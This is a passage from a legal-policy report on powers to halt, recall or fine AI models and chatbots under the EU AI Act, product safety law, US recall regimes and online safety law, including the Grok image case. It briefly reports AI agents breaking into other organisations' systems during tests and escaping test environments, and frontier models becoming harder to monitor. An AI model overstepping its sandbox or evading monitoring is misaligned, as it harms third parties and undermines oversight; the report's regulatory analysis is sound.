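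Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can see the full file under strict terms, but its own staff can see only redacted documents. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, which a court case can extend. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a further draft regulation with a similar time limit.

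### Hearings and courts

Under Article 94, providers have the procedural rights that EU product law gives to manufacturers. They normally get at least ten working days to comment before the authority imposes a measure, unless the matter is too urgent to wait.

A provider can challenge a Commission decision before the EU's General Court, normally within two months. When the decision imposes a fine, Article 101 gives the EU courts unlimited jurisdiction, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider could also challenge an urgent order, a decision demanding access to its model, or its designation under Article 52.

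A provider could probably challenge an Article 93 request directly, though this is less certain. EU courts hear actions only against acts with binding legal effects, and a request does not sound binding, but a company that ignores an Article 93 request can face a fine in the hundreds of millions. If the company could not sue at once, it would have to defy the request and wait for the fine before a judge reviewed it.

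Suing does not suspend the measure. The provider would have to ask the court separately for a suspension and show a plausible case and a risk of serious, irreparable harm. Without a suspension, it would have to keep the model off the European market or risk a fine while the judges decided.

### The urgent order

Article 5(3) of the July procedural rules lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens fining proceedings, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Most accounts of Article 93 leave this power out. The Commission can use it only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act. Article 5(3) does use the words "order" and "decision".

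This is the closest thing the EU has to an emergency power to stop a frontier model. The Commission could use it before launch and without a completed evaluation. The need for an infringement is a smaller obstacle than it would be in China, because Article 55 makes inadequate handling of systemic risk an infringement in itself. If a model writes attack code after a short prompt and its provider has no fix, the Commission could plausibly say that the provider has failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

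The legal basis for interim orders is open to challenge, though. The Commission adopted these rules under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it set the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fining proceedings. The power to keep a product off the market is more than a detailed arrangement, and Parliament and the member states did not provide for interim orders in this part of the Act. A provider facing one would argue that the Commission had given itself a power only the legislature could grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already covers market restrictions and that product law already allows urgent action without a hearing. No court has ruled on the point.

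### The record since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the same date for full enforcement against those models. The delay matters little for frontier models, since the leading models of late 2026 all came out after the cut-off. The procedural rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

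In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each informally briefed the Commission before announcing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). An official said on 31 July that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and the Commission did not name its recipients. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither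 published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies were among those contacted, according to Arab48.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers. Elsewhere in EU law, that phrase can mean that the recipient may decline to answer. According to Mondaq, the AI Act lets a company decline a simple request about certain AI *systems*, but a request about a general-purpose *model* under Article 91 is binding.

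In October the Commission's inquiries focused on the incidents. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel that one topic of the inquiries was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

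The Commission contacted both companies again in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any Article 92 evaluation, Article 93 request, interim order or fine. The only publicly known steps were requests for information, which do not establish wrongdoing.

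In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of measures, including fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The Commission has added 38 staff to the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

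Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case against companies of this size, and political pressure from the United States may slow the work. According to Soares, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law in the summer.

### No approval before launch

A company that has notified the Commission of its model and heard nothing back may release it. By contrast, EU merger law generally bars companies from completing a large merger until the Commission has cleared it. Virkkunen's comments, reported by cash.ch, suggest that much depends on the provider's own judgement. She argued that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should not put it on the market.

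Defenders of the Act can reply that the AI Office is involved well before launch. It can receive the notification before training ends, and the duty to assess and reduce risks applies during development. The AI Office can therefore ask questions early, and a company that expects to deal with the same officials for years has good reason to listen to their concerns.

The reply is more persuasive about what the AI Office will know than about what it can prevent. In the notification, a developer has to show that the model meets the condition for systemic risk, and it can do this with a compute figure before anyone has measured a dangerous capability. Under the code, the full safety report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a company can deliver it up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim report and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. Officials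 could therefore receive the most important document on launch day, which may be too late if the model's weights are released openly.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models themselves before anyone else can. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. Whether the Act covers this internal use is disputed.

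The case against the Act covering in-house use of a model starts with Article 2. It applies the Act to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market, which doesn't seem to include in-house use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research and prototyping models, which supports the same reading. Further exemptions cover testing before release and models built solely for scientific research.

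Pistillo finds the best argument for coverage in Recital 97, part of the preamble that guides how courts read the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying the system for the provider's "own use in the Union". Suppose an American laboratory gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin. The agent is a system used in the Union, so on this reading the Act covers the model inside it. The argument is weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use the agent, although the Act also covers some foreign systems whose output people use in the Union.

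A frontier laboratory would struggle to rely on the recital's exception for non-essential internal processes if it uses the agent to build its next commercial model.

The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the agents were in a test. The Act's exemption for testing before release seems to cover this situation, and lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that it puts the incidents out of the Act's reach. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. The agents did reach the real world, but their escape does not meet that definition.

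The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market or went on the market later. The provider must then meet the Article 55 duties for that model, which cover risks arising from its development, and a break-in during testing is strong evidence of how well the provider managed those risks. The Commission may have no power over a model that the provider never releases and uses only in experiments.

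### Published weights

Under the Act, offering a model as a free download in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market. Open-source providers are exempt from some documentation requirements unless their model has systemic risk.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt | Applies |
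| Information for companies building on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, if the provider is foreign | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Applies | Applies |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

The provider of an open-weight frontier model therefore has the same duties as the provider of a hosted one. The remedies differ, because Article 93 applies only to providers. The Commission cannot use it against a website that hosts a copy of someone else's model or a company that runs one.

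Most people who modify a model also fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. Removing a model's safeguards by further training takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so a person who publishes a version without safeguards would normally have no obligations to the Commission under these rules.

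The Commission can use Article 55 to argue for acting before a model's weights are published, since a provider that knows it can never take a model back should need stronger evidence of safety before releasing it. It could do so through an interim order, if the courts uphold that power. A foreign laboratory with no staff or assets in the EU could still publish the weights from home, and the Commission would have to find a way to collect its fine.

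## Product safety law and recalls of AI software

The words "withdraw" and "recall" in Article 93 come from product safety law, which authorities in many countries already use to take dangerous goods off the market. Under that law an authority can sometimes act within days, regardless of how much computing power went into the product. But legislators wrote it mainly for physical goods. Whether it covers a frontier model depends on whether the model counts as a product and on whom it endangers.

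### How a recall works

If a folding chair sold in the EU keeps collapsing, the main law that applies is the General Product Safety Regulation, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). A manufacturer with reason to believe its product is dangerous must immediately fix, withdraw or recall it, and inform consumers and the authorities. If it does nothing, a national market surveillance authority assesses the risk and tells the company to act by a deadline. The authority's powers come from the Market Surveillance Regulation (European Union, 2024, consolidated version).

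The company can normally comment before the authority acts, as under Article 94 of the AI Act, but in an urgent case the authority can act at once and hear the company afterwards. If the company still refuses, the authority bans the chair or orders its withdrawal or recall. If the risk is serious, the authority must notify the EU's Safety Gate alert system within four working days of the measure. The Commission then has up to four more working days to check the notification before it alerts the other countries. Buyers can usually choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice may not use words that play down the danger, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary".

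### Is a chatbot a product?

The Regulation covers "any item" that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) interpret this to include intangible items and give chatbots as an example. The Regulation excludes services but covers products that consumers use as part of a service. A company could therefore argue that a chatbot it runs on its own servers is a service. The guidelines suggest that the Commission would disagree, but they don't bind the courts.

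A frontier model is probably not a consumer product until someone builds an app on it, because few consumers could run weights that need a rack of server chips. A small model that runs on a laptop might be one even without an app.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, also treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It helps injured people claim compensation but does not empower any authority to block or recall a product.

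The next step, the risk assessment, is harder. A product must be safe under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", and authorities must consider any ability it has to learn and change. The Commission's guidelines count depression, anxiety and poor sleep as health risks, so a chatbot that made vulnerable users more depressed could be a dangerous product. But the Regulation protects the health and safety of consumers, so it does not cover a bank's losses when a chatbot helps someone break into the bank. An authority also cannot call a chatbot dangerous merely because a competitor's has better safeguards.

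If the authority finds a danger, it can demand a fix or have the product made inoperable. If the risk affects only certain users, it can set conditions for further supply, such as an age check on a chatbot that is unsafe for children. When nothing else would remove a serious risk, it can order a website or app to take down content about the product. If the site ignores that order, the authority can require internet companies to restrict access to the site. A chatbot's website is arguably such a site, so a national authority may be able to block access to a foreign chatbot, which Article 93 does not let the Commission do to a model.

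Article 28 of the Regulation also gives the Commission an emergency power to ban a product across the EU. The ban can take immediate effect in urgent cases and normally extends to exports. The Commission may use this power only if other EU procedures for that product can't deal with the risk. It can't use it at all for products subject to specific requirements in EU harmonisation law. The provider of a chatbot would argue that the AI Act rules out Article 28 on both grounds.

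The Regulation is stricter than the AI Act on people who modify a product. Under Article 13, anyone who changes a product in a way that creates a new hazard or increases the risk can become its manufacturer and take on all of a manufacturer's duties. Removing a chatbot's safeguards could meet that test, which has no compute threshold. But the rule does not cover changes that consumers make for their own use, and a hobbyist who posts the altered version for free may not be engaged in commercial activity.

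### The AI Act's procedure for risky systems

The AI Act has its own recall procedure for AI systems, which the 2026 Digital Omnibus amended. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Under Article 79, an authority that has reason to think a system endangers the health, safety or fundamental rights of anyone, whether or not they use the system, must check whether it complies with the Act.

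If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the operator fails, the authority imposes a provisional ban or recall in its own country and notifies the other countries. They and the Commission have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar action. If somebody does, the Commission has up to six months from the notification to decide whether the measure is justified. Both periods are shorter for practices that the Act prohibits.

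The weakness of Article 79 is that it requires a breach of the Act as well as a risk. Few of the Act's rules apply to an ordinary chatbot, mainly the bans on certain practices, such as some kinds of harmful manipulation, and some transparency rules. A chatbot that writes attack code after a short prompt may comply with all of them. Article 82 allows an authority to act against a system that complies with the Act and is still dangerous, but only if the system is "high-risk", a category based mainly on uses such as hiring or medical devices. The Omnibus has also postponed the main duties for those systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

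Two other articles cover narrower cases. Article 80 lets an authority reclassify a system that its provider wrongly labelled as not high-risk. Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as a safety marking, and can lead to a recall if the provider doesn't correct the problem.

### One company, model and chatbot

Most leading developers sell a chatbot built on their own model. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive competence to enforce the AI Act against such systems from 2 August 2026. The same applies if two companies in one group make the model and the system, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Previously the AI Office could supervise systems built on the provider's own model, but its competence wasn't exclusive.

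National authorities still enforce the AI Act in some sectors, including critical infrastructure and products with their own EU safety laws, such as toys. They also enforce it for systems that one company builds on an unrelated company's model. They can ask the AI Office to look into a system it supervises, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The Omnibus transfers only enforcement of the AI Act to the Office, so national authorities seem to retain their powers under general product safety law over a chatbot that the Office supervises.

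| Power | What it covers | Who acts | What the authority must find |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products, including chatbots | Mainly national authorities | A danger to consumers' health or safety |
| AI Act, Article 79 | AI systems | AI Office or national authority, depending on who made the model and where the system is used | A risk and a breach of the Act |
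| AI Act, Article 82 | High-risk systems that comply with the Act | Same as Article 79 | A risk despite compliance |

The AI Office has stronger sanctions against these systems than against models. It has the national authorities' powers under the Market Surveillance Regulation, including the power to order restrictions on access to a website. It can also impose a penalty for each day that a company ignores an order. The wording is awkward but seems to cap the daily penalty at 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €40 billion, that is about €5.5 million a day, or €2 billion over a year.

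Frontier models are subject to demanding safety duties, but these are backed mainly by requests and fines. The AI Office has stronger tools, namely orders and daily penalties, for enforcing the few duties that apply to chatbots built on those models.

### American consumer products and cars

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) handles recalls of household goods. Its 1972 governing statute defines a consumer product as an "article" that people use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. This clearly includes a talking toy but may not include a chatbot opened in a browser, because the word suggests a physical object and the definition does not mention software. The statute also addresses injury and illness, so even a broad reading would not cover a model that helps criminals steal data.

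*AI-Relevant Regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the broader view that AI systems are in many cases consumer products, though its author describes the research as very high level. Staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) have been more cautious. Their *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* proposes a way to assess AI *in* consumer products, and carries a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor accepted it. The CPSC also could not easily write new rules for chatbots, because in most instances it must defer to voluntary industry standards, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* explains.

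The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not face this difficulty, because it regulates vehicles and the software is part of the vehicle. In March 2026 Ford recalled an estimated 254,640 Ford and Lincoln vehicles because a software fault could make an image-processing unit reset unexpectedly. Drivers could lose the rearview camera, lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot monitoring and the system that helps prevent collisions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Ford recalling 267,000 vehicles to address multiple issues*, the remedy was a free software update, at a dealership or over the air.

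In this setting, "recall" means that the company admits a safety defect, tells owners and fixes it for free, while owners keep the product and continue to use it. The fix can come before the public announcement. News Ghana's *Tesla Recalls 218,000 Vehicles Over Rearview Camera Delay* reports that when Tesla's recall of 218,868 cars over a delayed camera image became public in May 2026, more than 99.92% of them already had the new software. At most about 175 cars still needed it.

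The closest parallel to recalling a hosted model is a recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded stretch of road. On faster roads, its software could slow down for standing water but fail to stop. The same day Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions and sent an interim update to all 3,791 affected vehicles, and four days later it started the formal recall. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* notes that Waymo could do this without notifying customers because it owns the whole fleet. Regulators estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. A software flaw is present in every copy of the program, whereas a manufacturing fault may affect only some of the chairs in a batch.

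An AI company could likewise patch a hosted model overnight or restrict its use until a better fix was ready, but people who had downloaded a model's weights could decline the update.

### AI toys

So far the best-known withdrawals of AI products over a model's output have involved toys, and the companies acted without a regulator's order. Kumma, a teddy bear from the Chinese company FoloToy, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 13 November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that the bear would discuss sexual practices at length and tell users where to find knives and matches. FoloToy withdrew it the next day and OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access, according to The Independent's *AI-powered plushie pulled from shelves after giving advice on BDSM sex*. Tribune Online's *‘I can’t help you kill yourself’* later reported that the withdrawal was temporary.

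OpenAI's role in this matters, even though the product is a minor one, because a toy that depends on a hosted model may stop talking when the model's provider cuts off access. This includes toys already sold, and the provider can do it without withdrawing the model from anyone else. Jenny Gibson, a co-author of a Cambridge study of AI toys, wants AI companies to revoke access when toy makers lack proper safeguards, according to The Week's *Why AI-powered toys are ringing alarm bells*.

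A much larger removal followed a year later. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 organisations and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe. By 2 December Amazon was well on the way to removing most of them, according to Mint's *Chucky-like AI toys raise child safety fears*, while eBay had not taken similar action. Amazon now requires brands to get its approval before selling such toys, a stricter rule than most governments impose on chatbots. TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* mentions a five-year ban on sales of internet-connected AI toys in New York State. Because such a ban covers a whole category, officials need not find fault with any particular toy.

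In November 2026, a group of British MPs and peers urged ministers and retailers to withdraw AI toys until they were shown to be safe. The BBC had tested two of these toys. When asked what "sexual" meant, one answered as if the user were in danger and advised calling the emergency services. The BBC tried repeatedly to contact that toy's makers but failed. An authority seeking a recall would face the same problem and would have to turn to retailers.

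The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets British ministers write new product safety rules, but it does not itself ban or recall anything. Because the Act defines a product as a tangible item, rules made under it could cover a talking toy, including its software, but probably not a chatbot on a website. A government consultation on updating toy safety rules for AI and other new technologies closed on 6 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Toy Marketed for Three-Year-Olds Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You'*. For now, authorities can issue withdrawal and recall notices under regulations from 2005.

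### Could recall law become a general stop power?

Product safety powers already exist and need no new AI statute, but they may be hard to use to stop a frontier model in an emergency. A recall concerns a defect in a defined product with a foreseeable use. A chair that collapses is defective because it is made for sitting on, whereas a general model has no such defined purpose. If it finds a flaw in a hospital's software, it may be helping the hospital's security team or an attacker, and in both cases it works as designed. Just as authorities don't recall kitchen knives for being sharp, a model's ability to find such flaws may not count as a defect.

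An authority needs to identify only one testable hazard in one product, not define everything the product is for. Waymo's software has to handle an enormous range of situations, yet regulators could describe its fault in a sentence. GPT-4o was a general model too, but when it was put inside a teddy bear, its users and their likely questions were easy to foresee. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation covers all reasonably foreseeable use, even if it is improper. Once researchers have published a prompt that bypasses a chatbot's safeguards, the chatbot's maker can hardly claim that people trying it was unforeseeable.

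That answer is convincing for a chatbot that harms its own users in a specific way, but much weaker for the risks from frontier models that most worry governments. If the hazard is a particular prompt that bypasses the model's safeguards, the company can block it, and the authority then has little reason to keep the product off the market, even though someone may find another prompt the following week. Even Waymo's software, which only has to drive, had four safety recalls in 28 months, according to WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026). If the hazard is the model's skill at attacking computer systems, there may be no defect to repair, and the authority would have to argue that the product is too dangerous to sell at all. Consumer safety law allows that argument in principle, but the people at risk would mostly be the attacker's victims rather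 than the product's users.

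## Online safety regulators and AI chatbots and image generators

Product safety law mainly protects people who use a product, but AI can also harm people who never use it. Online safety law protects some of them, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered and posted. Regulators can fine the service that carried the image, and in some countries they can get internet providers to block the service. Their first big AI case, in January 2026, concerned Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had built into his social network X.

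### Which chatbots the law covers

Legislators wrote online safety laws with social networks and search engines in mind. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users can see each other's content. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers companies that carry or store other people's content, and puts the heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that answers one person in private fits neither law well, because the company's own model writes the answer and no other user sees it.

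Ofcom (2026), the UK communications regulator, has explained which features of a chatbot bring it under the Act:

| What the chatbot can do | What the Online Safety Act regulates |
|---|---|
| Let users share its output with other users | The shared content |
| Search several websites or databases for its answers | What users find in or through the search results |
| Generate pornography | Age checks |
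| None of these | Nothing |

Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains that the Act treats AI output that users share on a social network as user content, just like anything a person has made. Most leading chatbots can also search the web, so the Act covers part of what they do. The search duties can apply when a chatbot finds a page of bomb-making instructions and repeats them, but generally don't when it writes the same instructions from what it learned in training.

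Ofcom has used the pornography rules to act against some services it could not otherwise regulate. In January 2026 it opened a case against Novi, which runs a companion chatbot (one that plays a character for the user to talk to), over its age checks. It had already fined a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make people in photographs appear naked. According to Mondaq, that fine was also for weak age checks, so it did not penalise the undressing itself.

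### From an information notice to a blocked site

Ofcom can start with an information notice, a legally binding demand for documents or data. If it suspects a breach, it opens an investigation. It then sends the company a provisional decision, considers the reply and makes a final decision, which can require specific changes and impose a fine.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. A company with revenue of £20 billion could therefore be fined up to £2 billion, over three times what the European Commission could impose on it under the AI Act's rules for models.

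Actual fines can be small. Ofcom sent the message board 4chan an information notice in April 2025, got no answer and opened an investigation in June. In October it fined the site £20,000 for ignoring two notices, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days, according to BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* (2025). The daily penalty could add at most £6,000.

Ofcom cannot block a service itself, but in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance it can ask a court to order payment companies or advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block access. The court may do so only where this is appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in the UK (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). It can make an interim order before Ofcom reaches a final decision. But Ofcom describes the legal bar as high and says it is unlikely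 to seek blocks routinely, given their effect on freedom of expression.

### The Grok images

On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and X users began asking the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* gives an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women generated in nine days. At least 23,000 images showed child sexual abuse, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). The practice may have begun earlier. The research group AI Forensics looked at posts from 25 December to 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*.

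Authorities in several countries reacted within days.

| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry | Gave X 72 hours to act on unlawful images and report back |
| 5 January | Ofcom | Gave X until 9 January to explain its safeguards |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its Grok documents until the end of the year |
| 10 January | Indonesia | Blocked Grok |
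| 11 January | Malaysia | Blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation into xAI |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X |

Of these authorities, only Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocked access to Grok. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reported that the blocks were already in place when Ofcom opened its case. After X promised further safeguards, Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days, and Indonesia on 1 February, after 22 days.

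In India, the ministry instead warned X that it could lose the immunity from liability that platforms normally have for what users post. About a week later, X reportedly told officials that it had blocked some 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. In the United States, California's attorney general followed his investigation with a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI a week later. Such letters warn of a lawsuit but are not court orders.

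X first restricted the feature on 8 January by limiting some functions to paying subscribers. This did not satisfy the Commission, whose spokesman Thomas Regnier said that child abuse material was not a "premium privilege", according to Sigmalive's *Έρευνα στα συστήματα συστάσεων Grok και X βάσει του DSA*. On 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers. By then the most visible part of the problem had lasted about two weeks. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026).

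It is hard to say which authority deserves the credit, since so many acted in the same fortnight and press coverage was heavy. None had yet made a finding against X over the images.

### Ofcom's case since then

Ofcom's investigation covers X, where users shared the images. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok app because of the way the Act treats chatbots. It could therefore pursue an illegal image on X, but not the same image made by the same model in the app.

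xAI changed the standalone app anyway. According to an October update from Ofcom, the company restricted images of real people in revealing clothing there in January, after talks with the regulator. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since stopped UK users from making or viewing pornography with the app's image generator and barred its companion characters from having sexually explicit conversations with them. Ofcom was relying partly on persuasion, though for pornography it could also use the Act's age-check rules.

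Ofcom found during the investigation that some pornography on X was accessible to users who had not proved their age. X fixed this, and Ofcom dropped that part of the case to focus on illegal content and on how X handles reports and complaints. By mid-October, nine months after opening the investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision.

### The Commission's case under the Digital Services Act

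The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including the spread of illegal content. The Commission is examining whether X did this for Grok. It is also asking whether X sent it a risk assessment before deploying the feature, as platforms must when a new function significantly changes their risks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU opens fresh probe into X over sexually explicit images*. This requirement is the DSA's nearest equivalent to a check before release, but platforms do not have to wait for permission to deploy.

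X's annual risk reports show how little such a duty can achieve when the company decides what to report on. Vergnolle read all three and found that none assessed Grok as a risk. One classified the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system, and that the Commission should now say so clearly.

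The maximum fine under the DSA is 6% of worldwide turnover. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures if it makes a prima facie finding of a breach and users face a risk of serious damage. The DSA itself grants this power, so it has a firmer legal basis than the Commission's interim orders against AI models. The Commission said in January that it could impose interim measures if X made no meaningful adjustments, but X had already restricted the feature by then, which made urgency harder to show.

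As a last resort, the Commission can ask national authorities to seek a court order temporarily restricting access to a platform. The platform's breach must be ongoing, cause serious harm and involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

The case was still open on 3 December 2026. It could take years, judging by an earlier one. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later over advertising transparency, deceptive design and researchers' access to data.

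### What Britain changed in 2026

The Grok episode embarrassed the British government because its new Online Safety Act did not fully cover the chatbot. In February, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to make chatbot providers comply with the Act's illegal content duties (Ziady, 2026, *AI chatbots to face strict online safety rules in UK*).

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, does not impose those duties itself, but section 248 lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". The regulations can cover foreign services and give Ofcom its usual information and enforcement powers over them. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the minister Sarah Jones said that general chatbots such as Grok would have to remove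 illegal intimate images proactively or face enforcement. In an earlier debate, also in Parallel Parliament, a critic in the House of Lords objected that the power was very broad, did not define a chatbot and ignored content that harms children without being illegal. *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that MPs also rejected a proposal to make developers of harmful chatbots criminally liable.

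In November 2026 the illegal content duties for chatbots were still only a government plan, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*. A chatbot with none of the features in the first table is therefore still outside the Act, as it was in February.

The reference to priority offences, which include terrorism and fraud, could matter more for frontier models than the rules on images. Ministers could require a chatbot provider to reduce the risk that terrorists use its model to prepare an attack, even if nobody posts the answers. This would bring Ofcom close to supervising dangerous capabilities, though only where they help someone commit a priority offence.

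The 2026 Act also gives social networks and search services 48 hours to deal with reported intimate images, and it creates offences that can apply to a model's weights. One covers making, possessing or supplying image generators for child sexual abuse material. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the Act criminalises AI models "optimised" for that purpose. A similar offence covers tools for creating fake intimate images, including "information in electronic form", according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). Once such an offence is in force, police can act against someone who has the model on a home computer, which no order to a developer could achieve. The offences would probably not cover a general model that nobody has adapted for abuse.

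### Australia's codes for AI companions

Australia's eSafety Commissioner regulates some one-to-one chatbots directly. Industry bodies draft codes, which become enforceable when the Commissioner registers them. Since March 2026 these codes have required AI companion services to keep children out of conversations that are sexually explicit or encourage self-harm, which in practice means checking users' ages. The Commissioner can direct a company to comply and seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if it doesn't.

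A separate Australian standard, in force since December 2024, extends to platforms that distribute AI models. It addresses the worst illegal material, such as child abuse and pro-terrorist content. Legislators can therefore apply online safety law to the sites where people download model weights.

### The EU ban on intimate-image tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the ban also applies to services without sufficient protections against such misuse, and to people who deliberately use AI for it. It can therefore cover a general chatbot whose maker never intended it to make such material.

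That closes part of the gap in the AI Act's recall procedure, which generally requires a breach of the Act as well as a risk. If a chatbot produced images like Grok's today because of inadequate safeguards, the provider would be in breach, and the AI Office or a national authority could start that procedure. The maximum fine for a company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

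Enforcement started slowly. On the ban's first day, people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing sites, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed their national regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still in draft.

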